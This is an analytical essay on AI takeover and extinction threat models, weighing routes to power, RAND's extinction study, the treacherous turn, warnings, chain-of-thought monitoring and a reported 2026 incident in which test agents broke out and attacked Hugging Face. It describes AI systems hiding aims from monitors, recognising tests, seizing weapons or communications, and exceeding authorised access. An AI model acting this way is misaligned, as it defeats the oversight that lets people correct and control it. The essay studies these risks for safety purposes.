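Even a large lead may not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy still could not count on destroying all the Soviet ones in a first strike. An AI would have the same problem with several countries at once. Suppose 15 missile submarines are at sea and the AI has a 95% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, it disables all 15 only 46% of the time. With a 99% chance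 for each, it succeeds 86% of the time, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that at least one submarine survives and can retaliate.

An AI might do better by attacking something the submarines have in common, such as their communications. But British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe, with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government, and hacking cannot change those orders.

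Deterrence works best against a known enemy that attacks openly and has something to lose in a known place. An AI takeover might not meet these conditions. The victims might not know at first whose AI was responsible, as happened at Hugging Face in July. A government that discovered a hostile AI in data centres near its own cities could hardly fire nuclear missiles at them. Nor would it launch missiles because some officials had started to rely on an AI's advice, and an AI might take power through many such small steps. Nuclear weapons are therefore a serious obstacle to conquest by force, but a much weaker one to a takeover from within.

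### Power that people hand over

Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems most of their power, because doing so is profitable. Companies would use huge numbers of these systems in management, factories, vehicles and military aircraft. Most of the systems would behave well for years while they waited for an opportunity, as people often do before a revolution, and when they acted, they would not have to defeat any military forces they already operated.

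An insider may need little force to seize power. Coup plotters seldom command most of the army. They seize a few important buildings and the broadcaster, and the rest of the army waits to see who is winning. AI systems that handled an army's communications could tell every unit that the others had already surrendered.

This reply is good and greatly reduces the skill that a takeover requires, but it assumes a lot about people, who would have to give AI control of weapons, remove the manual controls, and continue after incidents like the one in July. Military competition makes some of this plausible, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But it also gives rival states a strong reason not to use each other's AI. American and Chinese systems would then probably come from different developers, and they would have to conspire with each other despite being built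 to fight each other.

The kind of access also matters. An AI that schedules an army's supplies can stop its lorries, which might be disastrous in a war, but it can't make soldiers arrest the government. An AI that runs the power grid could cause a blackout and demand concessions, but a long blackout would also shut down its own computers.

### Combinations that would be enough

Skill, numbers, access and coordination can partly replace one another, so AI systems could reach a decisive strategic advantage in different ways. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four types, according to whether one system could win alone or several would have to act together or at the same time.) Each of the following combinations would probably be enough for a takeover if its assumptions held.

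| Combination | Capability | Numbers | Access at the start | Coordination | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overpowering system | Extreme | A few copies may do | Very little | Only among its own copies | Skill can make up for a lack of money, weapons and time, even against nuclear states |
| A remote workforce | Equal to skilled professionals in nearly all computer work, and reliable for months | Hundreds of millions | Computers that people can't shut down | Close among the copies, while most other AI joins or stays out | The copies can acquire factories, robots or weapons before people stop them |
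| Insiders | Competent at jobs they already do | As many as armies and key companies employ | Weapons, communications and power supplies in the major states | Systems from rival countries act together | People have given up manual control and don't detect the plot |
| Partners of a human faction | Good enough to give the faction an edge | Perhaps thousands | Whatever the faction controls | With the faction, and later among the copies | The faction wins and can't remove the AI afterwards |

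In late 2026 the remote workforce has perhaps half the hardware it needs, but its members are not yet reliable enough and have no factories. The insiders would need much less skill, but they mostly lack access, which governments can refuse to give them. The partnership requires the least capability from the AI, because people supply the soldiers and the legal authority. It would begin as a seizure of power by people, and would become an AI takeover only if the winners later tried to overrule the system and found that their own army and police obeyed it.

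## When everyone dies

An argument that AI will take over does not show that everyone will die, because AI in control might let people live. A prediction of extinction can mean that AI starts from a weak position and kills everyone despite resistance from people who still run the world, or that it kills everyone after taking over. The first requires far more capability. To take over, AI only has to end people's resistance, and after that nobody can stop it from killing everyone slowly.

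People who argue about AI risk often conflate humanity's loss of power with its extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of these arguments, found 12 speakers using the same chain of reasoning, in which a misaligned superintelligence "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity, causing extinction or catastrophic harm". But a group can be displaced without being killed, as a government is when it loses an election. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could and would seek to dominate the world, but whether this would mean extinction is "more controversial".

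### Killing everyone from a weak position

The best-known study of direct attacks is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

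RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. On diseases, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as unable to determine whether extinction was likely or to rule it out. They called deliberate heating a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. None of the three could cause extinction by accident.

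These verdicts are more worrying than Vermeer's summary that extinction would be very hard to bring about, because the team could rule out only one of the three scenarios. Although a single convincing scenario would have refuted the team's hypothesis, ruling out all three would not have proved it, because a fourth might work.

The team's main reason for doubt is the number of people an attack would have to kill. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because many would live in remote places or have cut themselves off when they heard what was happening.

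Survivors might still die out later. If 800,000 people were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 left, and the RAND team warns that so few people would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. A capable attacker might also combine several methods. How many more people that would kill depends on whether the same people survive each one. If two methods each killed all but one person in 10,000, and surviving one didn't affect the chance of surviving the other, only about 80 people would survive both. If the same remote communities escaped both, there would still be 800,000 survivors.

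The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the key physical systems
- the ability to get people's help, by persuasion or deception, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

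Surviving without people may be the hardest part for an AI. An AI that killed the staff of the power stations would soon lose its electricity and still have to deal with the survivors. Robots could remove this obstacle, and RAND has separately warned that millions of them might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But a robot that can hurt people is much easier to build than a workforce of robots that can repair a power grid and make new chips.

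### If AI takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom win by killing the whole population. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control in a similar way and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

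The comparison leaves out the rest of the five-day campaign, but adding those deaths still gives a figure well below 0.1%. A bigger problem is that the Dutch expected to live under the occupation. People who thought surrender meant death would have strong reason to keep fighting, so an AI could win with so few deaths only if people believed it would spare them. Germany also had an army ready to occupy the country, and an AI would need something equivalent.

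Even so, the Observatory is right that taking control first makes extinction much easier. Each of RAND's four requirements becomes less demanding, or disappears.

| Requirement | While people still run the world | After AI has taken control |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The AI must want extinction, because nobody stumbles into so difficult a task | Indifference may be enough, if the AI uses up what people need to live |
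| Physical systems | It must gain control of them against resistance | It already controls them |
| Human help and secrecy | It must fool people all over the world until it is too late | It can give orders, and has much less to hide |
| Survival without people | It must be ready before the attack begins | It can keep human workers while it builds their replacements |

A commenter accused the Observatory of changing the criteria, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The Observatory answered that whoever has sovereignty over a population can do what they want with it, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

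The Observatory's reply shows that the RAND study shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the total risk of extinction from AI, but it doesn't refute the team's findings about direct attacks. It also overstates the team's scepticism by saying that they judged all three scenarios highly unlikely. The gap is limited to this one study, since RAND also published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), on how to prepare for losing control of AI.

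The reply still depends on the takeover lasting. An AI that ruled for 20 years and then lost power might have killed a great many people, but it would not have had unlimited time. If its rule lasted, it could almost certainly cause extinction. Even the most thorough genocides of the 20th century left survivors, partly because some victims escaped across a border, and nobody could escape that way from an AI that ruled the whole world. Whether humans go extinct after a lasting takeover therefore depends mainly on the AI's goals.

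### Methods that nobody can name

The Observatory also asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Many predictions of extinction rely on technology that nobody has built, such as nanotechnology that could build weapons molecule by molecule, or don't specify a method. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect extinction think nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do once it had escaped control. They expect it to eventually divert resources away from human use, which would probably kill everyone.

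Yudkowsky and Soares think we can reasonably predict the outcome without knowing the method. Adler explains in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish will beat you, though nobody can predict which moves it will make.

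If an AI could do decades of research that people have not done, we could infer little about its ability to kill everyone from the fact that no known method would work. History gives this argument some support. In 1930, a committee studying how a single bomb might destroy a city could have gone through every known explosive and concluded that none would do it. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a single bomb in 1945.

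But their two easy calls, that an ice cube will melt and that a chess engine will beat a person, rest on a lot of experience. People have watched countless ice cubes melt and understand why they do. Chess engines have beaten people many thousands of times from an equal start, though people sometimes win when the engine has a large enough handicap. Nobody has seen a superintelligence in conflict with humanity, and nobody has a tested theory of how such a conflict would end. The chess example also supports a weaker conclusion than extinction, because a player can win while most of the opponent's pieces are still on the board.

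An unknown technology would still require equipment, materials and tests. An AI that ruled the world could develop it openly, but an AI in a weak position would have to hide its research from people who might be using AI to look for it. Those people might also invent defences that nobody can name yet. An argument can therefore reasonably appeal to unknown methods if it assumes extreme capability from the start, but that appeal doesn't show that an AI with only a limited advantage could overcome these obstacles.

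Some object that such predictions can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book whose title predicts that everyone will die ought to be full of evidence for it, and isn't. They have a stake in the matter, since critics tell them that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the danger seriously but also finds that people mostly describe extinction risk vaguely, without showing step by step how AI would get from its present abilities to a catastrophe.

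The objection that the theory is hard to test is strongest when the theory leaves the method unknown and says the AI will behave well until it is sure of winning. A year without incidents then fits the theory as well as an alarming one. However, a claim that is hard to test may still be true. Nobody can test whether a giant asteroid would kill everyone, but astronomers can check their predictions of its path and geologists can study the effects of earlier impacts. Someone who predicts extinction by AI can likewise break the prediction into steps and find evidence for some of them.

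### From disruption to extinction

RAND's scenarios require an AI that intends to kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also covers disasters that nobody intends, such as a failure that spreads from one essential service to another. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that global disruption doesn't imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse doesn't imply extinction. An argument from disruption to extinction therefore needs separate evidence for each step.

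The early links have the most evidence. AI systems have already caused harm outside where people meant them to operate, as at Hugging Face. Research on power grids, communications and other linked networks has shown how a failure in one can spread to the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this research relies on models with specified connections, so anyone who applies it to real infrastructure has to show that the real connections are similar and that the backups would fail too. Backups are most likely to fail together if they share a weakness, such as the same supplier or AI model.

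The next step in the argument is that nobody stops the damage in time. Researchers can test parts of this now by measuring how often staff detect a particular kind of dangerous behaviour in time to act, and how often they then stop it. The results might not apply to much more capable AI. Recovery from a local blackout is also weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide collapse, in which no unaffected region could send help.

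The link from collapse to extinction has the least evidence. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on power grids and global trade. Even a complete failure of modern infrastructure wouldn't kill the people who could live without it, so an argument for extinction needs to identify something else that would. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a population too small to reproduce from one that is already extinct, since the progression from the first to the second depends on biology and on the survivors' remaining technology.

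They express the structure as a formula. Applied to extinction alone, it is

P(extinction) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(extinction without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction if C happens. The last term covers any route to extinction that doesn't pass through such a catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that C has a 10% chance of happening and ignore the last term. If one puts Q at 99% and the other at 50%, their estimates of the risk of extinction are 0.1% and 5%. New evidence about cyberattacks or power cuts might change how likely they think C is, but it would do very little to settle this fifty-fold disagreement.

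Q can also be misleading on its own. If ten of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and one of those ten ends in extinction, Q is 90%. If better safeguards then prevent eight of the nine survivable catastrophes, two catastrophes remain, one of which ends in extinction, so Q falls to 50%. The world has become safer, although any catastrophe that still happens is more likely to kill everyone.

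Moderately capable AI can do serious harm, but Sienicki and Sienicki don't think this shows that it could cause extinction. AI with bounded superiority could plausibly start a disaster, but whether anyone survived would depend mostly on how the disaster spread and how people responded.

### Why AI in control might spare people

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all conscious life that began on Earth, because it would have other uses for the resources. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that this would happen if the AI had no motive to keep people alive, but he doubts that AI in control would lack every such motive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die on average, with about a 25%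 chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His extinction estimate covers the 300 years after the takeover, and he counts some changes that AI might force on people's minds as deaths.

The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. An AI that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. If the AI could go on to use the resources of many other stars, he thinks the delay would reduce what it eventually gets by well under a billionth. Even a very slight concern for people could therefore save them, though perhaps only in a shelter on a ruined planet.

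An AI might have a slight motive to spare people because some concern for them was left over from training, or because it expected a reward from someone else who cared about them, such as aliens it might meet later. Greenblatt also includes bargains between parties who can never communicate but can predict what the other would do. He gives about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive of this kind, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would be too weak. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8).

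An AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die if it was extremely impatient, or if it was racing other AI systems and would fall behind by stopping to protect them. It might also neglect to protect them, as people often neglect things they care about only slightly. Allowing for all this, and for the possibility that the AI cares much more about people, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people, and about 5% for killing during the takeover or to hold on to power afterwards.

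The 85% chance that AI would care even a little is the most questionable of these numbers. A commenter on Greenblatt's post put it at no more than 10% to 15%. If 12% replaces 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from roughly 70% to 10%, and most people would probably die. The commenter argued that an AI would have real concern for people only if alignment had gone very well, in which case it would not have taken over.

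That argument is a good reason not to expect a kind ruler, but it treats alignment as nearly all or nothing. Training could fail to stop an AI from seizing power and still leave it with some concern for people, just as someone can want pandas to survive and still buy furniture made from the trees in their forests. But the AI might care about something that only resembles human welfare. The commenter expected that an AI with distorted concern would probably prefer crude simulated people who praise it all day. Neither estimate is based on measurement, and a wide range of probabilities seems reasonable.

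People might also survive because they are useful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI, stronger than humanity, that can either trade with people or steal from them. If it steals everything, people flee and there is less to steal later. Suppose people produce 100 units a year. An AI that takes everything gets 100 once, while one that takes 40 a year has 120 after three years. People can do better by threatening to produce only what they need to live on, which can force a patient AI to pay them in advance.

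In this model, humanity does badly when several conditions hold together. One is that people have nowhere to go, which would be true after a worldwide takeover. The threat to stop working also loses its force once the AI can do without people, just as their bargaining power disappears in Mohseni's model.

More capability doesn't steadily make extinction more likely. Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble winning and more reason to fear a revolt. But it might also need workers and human allies, which would give it a reason to stop well short of killing everyone. A far more powerful AI could take over with hardly any deaths, but would have no practical need for the survivors. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. If there were many rogue systems, at least one would be more likely to gain from killing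 people on a huge scale.

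## Whether there would be warnings first

A takeover attempt that failed would at least warn the survivors. Some people who expect extinction, including Soares, doubt that humanity would get even that much. The claim that there would be no warning can mean three different things:

- *Silence*: No weaker AI system fails in a way that people can see.
- *Neglect*: Weaker systems fail visibly, but people don't recognise the danger or don't act on it.
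- *Fixes that don't last*: People act, but their fixes don't work on stronger systems.

AI systems might give no warnings, people might ignore the warnings, or the fixes people make might not last. Only the first possibility is directly about capability, because it depends on what AI systems can hide and how well they judge their chances. Companies and governments could ignore a warning from AI of any ability. Whether fixes last depends on how much the stronger systems resemble the ones people learned from. Anyone who says there will be no warnings therefore has to argue that AI systems would give none, not just that people would ignore them.

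### The treacherous turn

The main argument that there would be no warnings comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He imagines developers who test an AI in a closed environment and find that it behaves better as it gets smarter. They expect this, since a more capable system should cause fewer accidents, and after a long run of good results they release it. But a misaligned AI that understood its situation would also have behaved well, because the developers would otherwise have stopped it. They are therefore mistaken to treat its good behaviour while it is weak as evidence of how it will behave later. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

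An AI that gives no warning before it acts must see that its aims conflict with its developers' and that it would lose if it acted now. It has to hide those aims from people who test it, read its reasoning and look inside its network. It also has to recognise when its chances are good enough. None of this requires extreme capability, but it does require sound judgement about a situation the AI has never been in. An AI can't practise that judgement as it can practise hacking.

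The AI also needs a reason to wait. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning today and would have a 60% chance in a year. If there is a 50% chance that its developers replace or retrain it before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance of winning, which is better than trying now. If there is a 95% chance that they do so, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, and it does better by trying now. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model that cared only about its own future would have little time to act. A model that expected its successors to share its goals could wait much longer.

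An AI could also turn on people without ever having deceived them. Suppose an AI wants people to smile. It might sincerely try to please them while that is the best way to get smiles, then stop once it could produce smiles another way. People reading its reasoning beforehand would find no plot because it wouldn't have one. But such an AI would probably take smaller shortcuts whenever it found them, and people could notice those.

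Even if one AI waited patiently, there would be warnings unless every weaker misaligned system that could cause a noticeable failure avoided causing one, no matter who built it or how badly its owners ran it.

### Trying too early

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks a treacherous turn is unlikely. Lies are hard to keep consistent, so a system with limited resources would find it easier to learn human values than to fake them. A post co-written with Stuart Armstrong restates this as a prediction, the "sordid stumble", that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive people about them.

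Human children fit this pattern, since they start lying years before they are good at it. But an AI might get through the clumsy stage much faster. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing about deception, including discussions of the treacherous turn, so an AI might know to wait as soon as it had anything to hide. Bostrom and Goertzel therefore disagree mostly about how long an AI would have bad aims without being able to conceal them. They also disagree about how obvious those aims would be, since people might mistake the AI's lapses for ordinary bugs.

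Even an AI that can lie well may misjudge its chances of winning. If it thinks they are 90% when they are really 10%, it will probably try, and probably fail where people can see it.

A simple formula shows how much silence asks of the weaker systems. Suppose there are *n* weaker misaligned systems, and each has an independent chance *p* of making an attempt that people notice. The chance of no warning is

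(1 − p)^n

If each of 20 systems has a 5% chance of giving a warning, the chance that none does is about 36%, so a warning is more likely than not. With 50 systems, the chance of no warning falls to 8%. This calculation assumes that the systems decide independently, so a million copies of one model in the same situation might count as one.

The systems may not be equally careful, and a single reckless one can make a warning much more likely. If 19 systems each have a 1% chance of giving themselves away and the twentieth has a 50% chance, the chance that none does is about 41%.

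A warning is less likely if AI systems behave alike. Developers train models in similar ways on similar data, so their systems might all be patient or all be impatient. Suppose there is a 75% chance that all 20 systems are too careful to give themselves away, and a 25% chance that each independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The average is still 5% per system, but the chance of no warning is about 75%, compared with 36% if the systems acted independently. If all 20 always did the same thing, it would be 95%.

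A sudden jump in capability also makes a warning less likely, because it reduces *n*, the number of systems that can make a noticeable attempt but can't win. Only those systems can give this kind of warning. If progress is so fast that developers build four of them instead of 20, the chance of no warning is 81%. If developers skip that range of ability, there will be no such warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that continues, fewer models will fall in the range where a failed attempt is possible.

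Nobody has measured *p* or *n*, so the formula's main use is to show what a confident prediction assumes. Someone who expects 20 independent systems and is 95% sure that none will give a warning must believe that each has only about a one-in-400 chance of giving one.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI waiting for its chance would need to know when people were testing it. Reports by AI developers and by Apollo Research in 2025 and 2026 describe models that recognise tests and mention this in their reasoning. Some models also consider how their behaviour in training will affect later models. In experiments with OpenAI in 2025, Apollo found that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they thought they were in a test. OpenAI calls it *metagaming* when a model reasons about how training or a test works so that it can score higher. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did a lot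 of this.

Good test results are less informative if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned model passes their test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognise the test and passes 20% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to 83%. If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence only to 52%.

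Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, where a plan to wait might appear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. This precaution is reasonable because OpenAI's own research in 2025 showed that a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to conceal its intentions, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

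Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

A treacherous turn would need these abilities, and they are improving, but they don't show that any model has the aims. A model could behave better when watched without planning anything. The July agents were mostly not trying to deceive people, which is mildly reassuring, though the review covered only one week of their activity. METR's example of the most severe cases was an agent that submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. The review is also weak evidence about more capable systems, because a model that hid its aims well would look much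 like a model with nothing to hide.

### The summer of 2026 as a test

The break-ins of 2026 show that AI systems can fail visibly long before any can take over. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called one of the incidents a relatively harmless warning shot. OpenAI also calls the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Soares has doubts about getting a warning, but WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had to take it as a "warning shot to not make them smarter".

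Others were less alarmed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told WTOP News that the abilities that let models attack computers also let them analyse threats and build defences. Hugging Face's use of AI to detect the attack supports his point. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the rhetoric overblown and described a contained experiment that people had noticed and caught. Bogen, who spoke in the week of the announcement, was too generous to OpenAI, which learned of the attack only after it ended.

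The incident is only partial evidence that warnings would precede a takeover attempt, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over. Their behaviour supports Goertzel's expectation that systems of limited ability will act rashly and misread their situation. It is weaker evidence about an AI with long-term aims, which would have much more to gain from patience.

According to OpenAI, some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and a few deleted things to stop the transfer of private data. Such disagreements would make a joint plot harder to keep secret, though systems that had learned the same aim might not disagree.

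Smaller failures were common. An OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in April that its model Mythos gained unauthorised access, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by a long-running model that the company's tests had missed before it let staff use the model. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

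### Warnings that people missed

The events of 2026 support the view that warnings would be ignored more than the view that there would be none. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times reported this in September, and Marcus (2026) reproduced its account in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

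The agents' reasoning contained clear signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models in these tests. The failure to catch the agents earlier therefore reflects OpenAI's priorities and procedures more than the agents' ability to hide.

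Outsiders may never hear about warnings of this kind. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said an earlier version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

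Frequent small failures can make people less careful. Engineers found that hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights before a failed seal destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Because each shuttle had landed safely, managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Companies could come to treat escapes by AI agents the same way if an agent leaves its closed environment every few weeks and they fix the flaw each time.

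### The response and its critics

People did act on the attack once OpenAI disclosed it. ARY News reported that more than 1,000 technology employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, and the company endorsed it.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system raises a top-priority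 alert and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.

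On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is therefore evidence of a more cautious policy after the summer, but not of a direct reaction to a failure.

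Critics think all this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China.

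Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic's new products meanwhile came out as usual, with one release in September and two in November. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

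OpenAI's pause was short too. By early September it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated a critical cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. A quick release isn't necessarily reckless if the new safeguards work, and Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the safeguards depend heavily on reading the model's reasoning, which he considers less and less reliable. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

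Governments did less than the companies asked. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed subsequent American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

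People responded to the warning, but on a smaller scale than the most worried critics wanted, perhaps because the damage was small. A disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which Russell thinks governments may need before they act, would be harder to dismiss. But if an AI caused such a disaster by trying to take over, it would probably be much closer to succeeding than the July agents were. Governments that wait for a more convincing warning may therefore have less time to respond.

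## Whether there is only one chance to get it right

A warning helps only if the lessons people draw from it still hold for an AI that could defeat humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt they will. They argue that people can survive many mistakes with weak systems, but that alignment has to work the first time an AI is able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

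Yudkowsky set out the one-chance argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He calls that chance the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He doesn't consider alignment impossible. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, he expects they would find working methods within a century. He would also settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He accepts that people can learn many things from systems too weak to kill them.

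The argument depends on two claims, which require different levels of AI capability. The first is that there will be a critical attempt, a point at which safety depends on what AI chooses to do. The second is that what people learn before then won't prepare them for it.

### When a single attempt is alarming

Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical attempt of a kind, because a drinker killed by poison in the water could not learn from the mistake. Likewise, a scientist who did a small experiment near a supervolcano could not learn from setting off an eruption that killed everyone. Neither the drinker nor the scientist has much reason to worry, because failure is so unlikely.

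By definition, nobody learns from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. This is alarming only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely, so someone who says we have just one chance with AI still has to show that we would probably fail. Carlsmith thinks an AI catastrophe may well be likely enough to warrant alarm.

The first critical attempt probably won't be the last, because a company that has built one AI able to take over will want to build a better one. Suppose people build ten such systems, and each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of surviving all ten is 35%. If people learn enough from each success to halve the risk from the next system, the chance of surviving all ten rises to 81%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the first system.

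People might learn less from surviving the first attempt than they think. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that an AI able to take over might not try because it wrongly believes it would lose. Its developers would then take its good behaviour as a success, although they had built a hostile system. Developers might also succeed without having solved anything. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who don't know whether their AI is only pretending to be aligned. If their training method never produces AIs that pretend, the developers will be safe however they proceed, even if they took an unacceptable gamble.

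People may not know when the critical attempt is happening, and there may be no exact moment. Carlsmith notes that successive systems might have a steadily rising chance of winning. If a system with a 20% chance tried, people would survive four times out of five and could try again. But they would get these extra chances only from a rash or desperate AI, since a patient one would wait for better odds.

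People could also make the decisive mistake before any AI is able to win. Another reader imagined people making the world economy depend on misaligned AI and discovering the misalignment only when they could no longer remove the AI.

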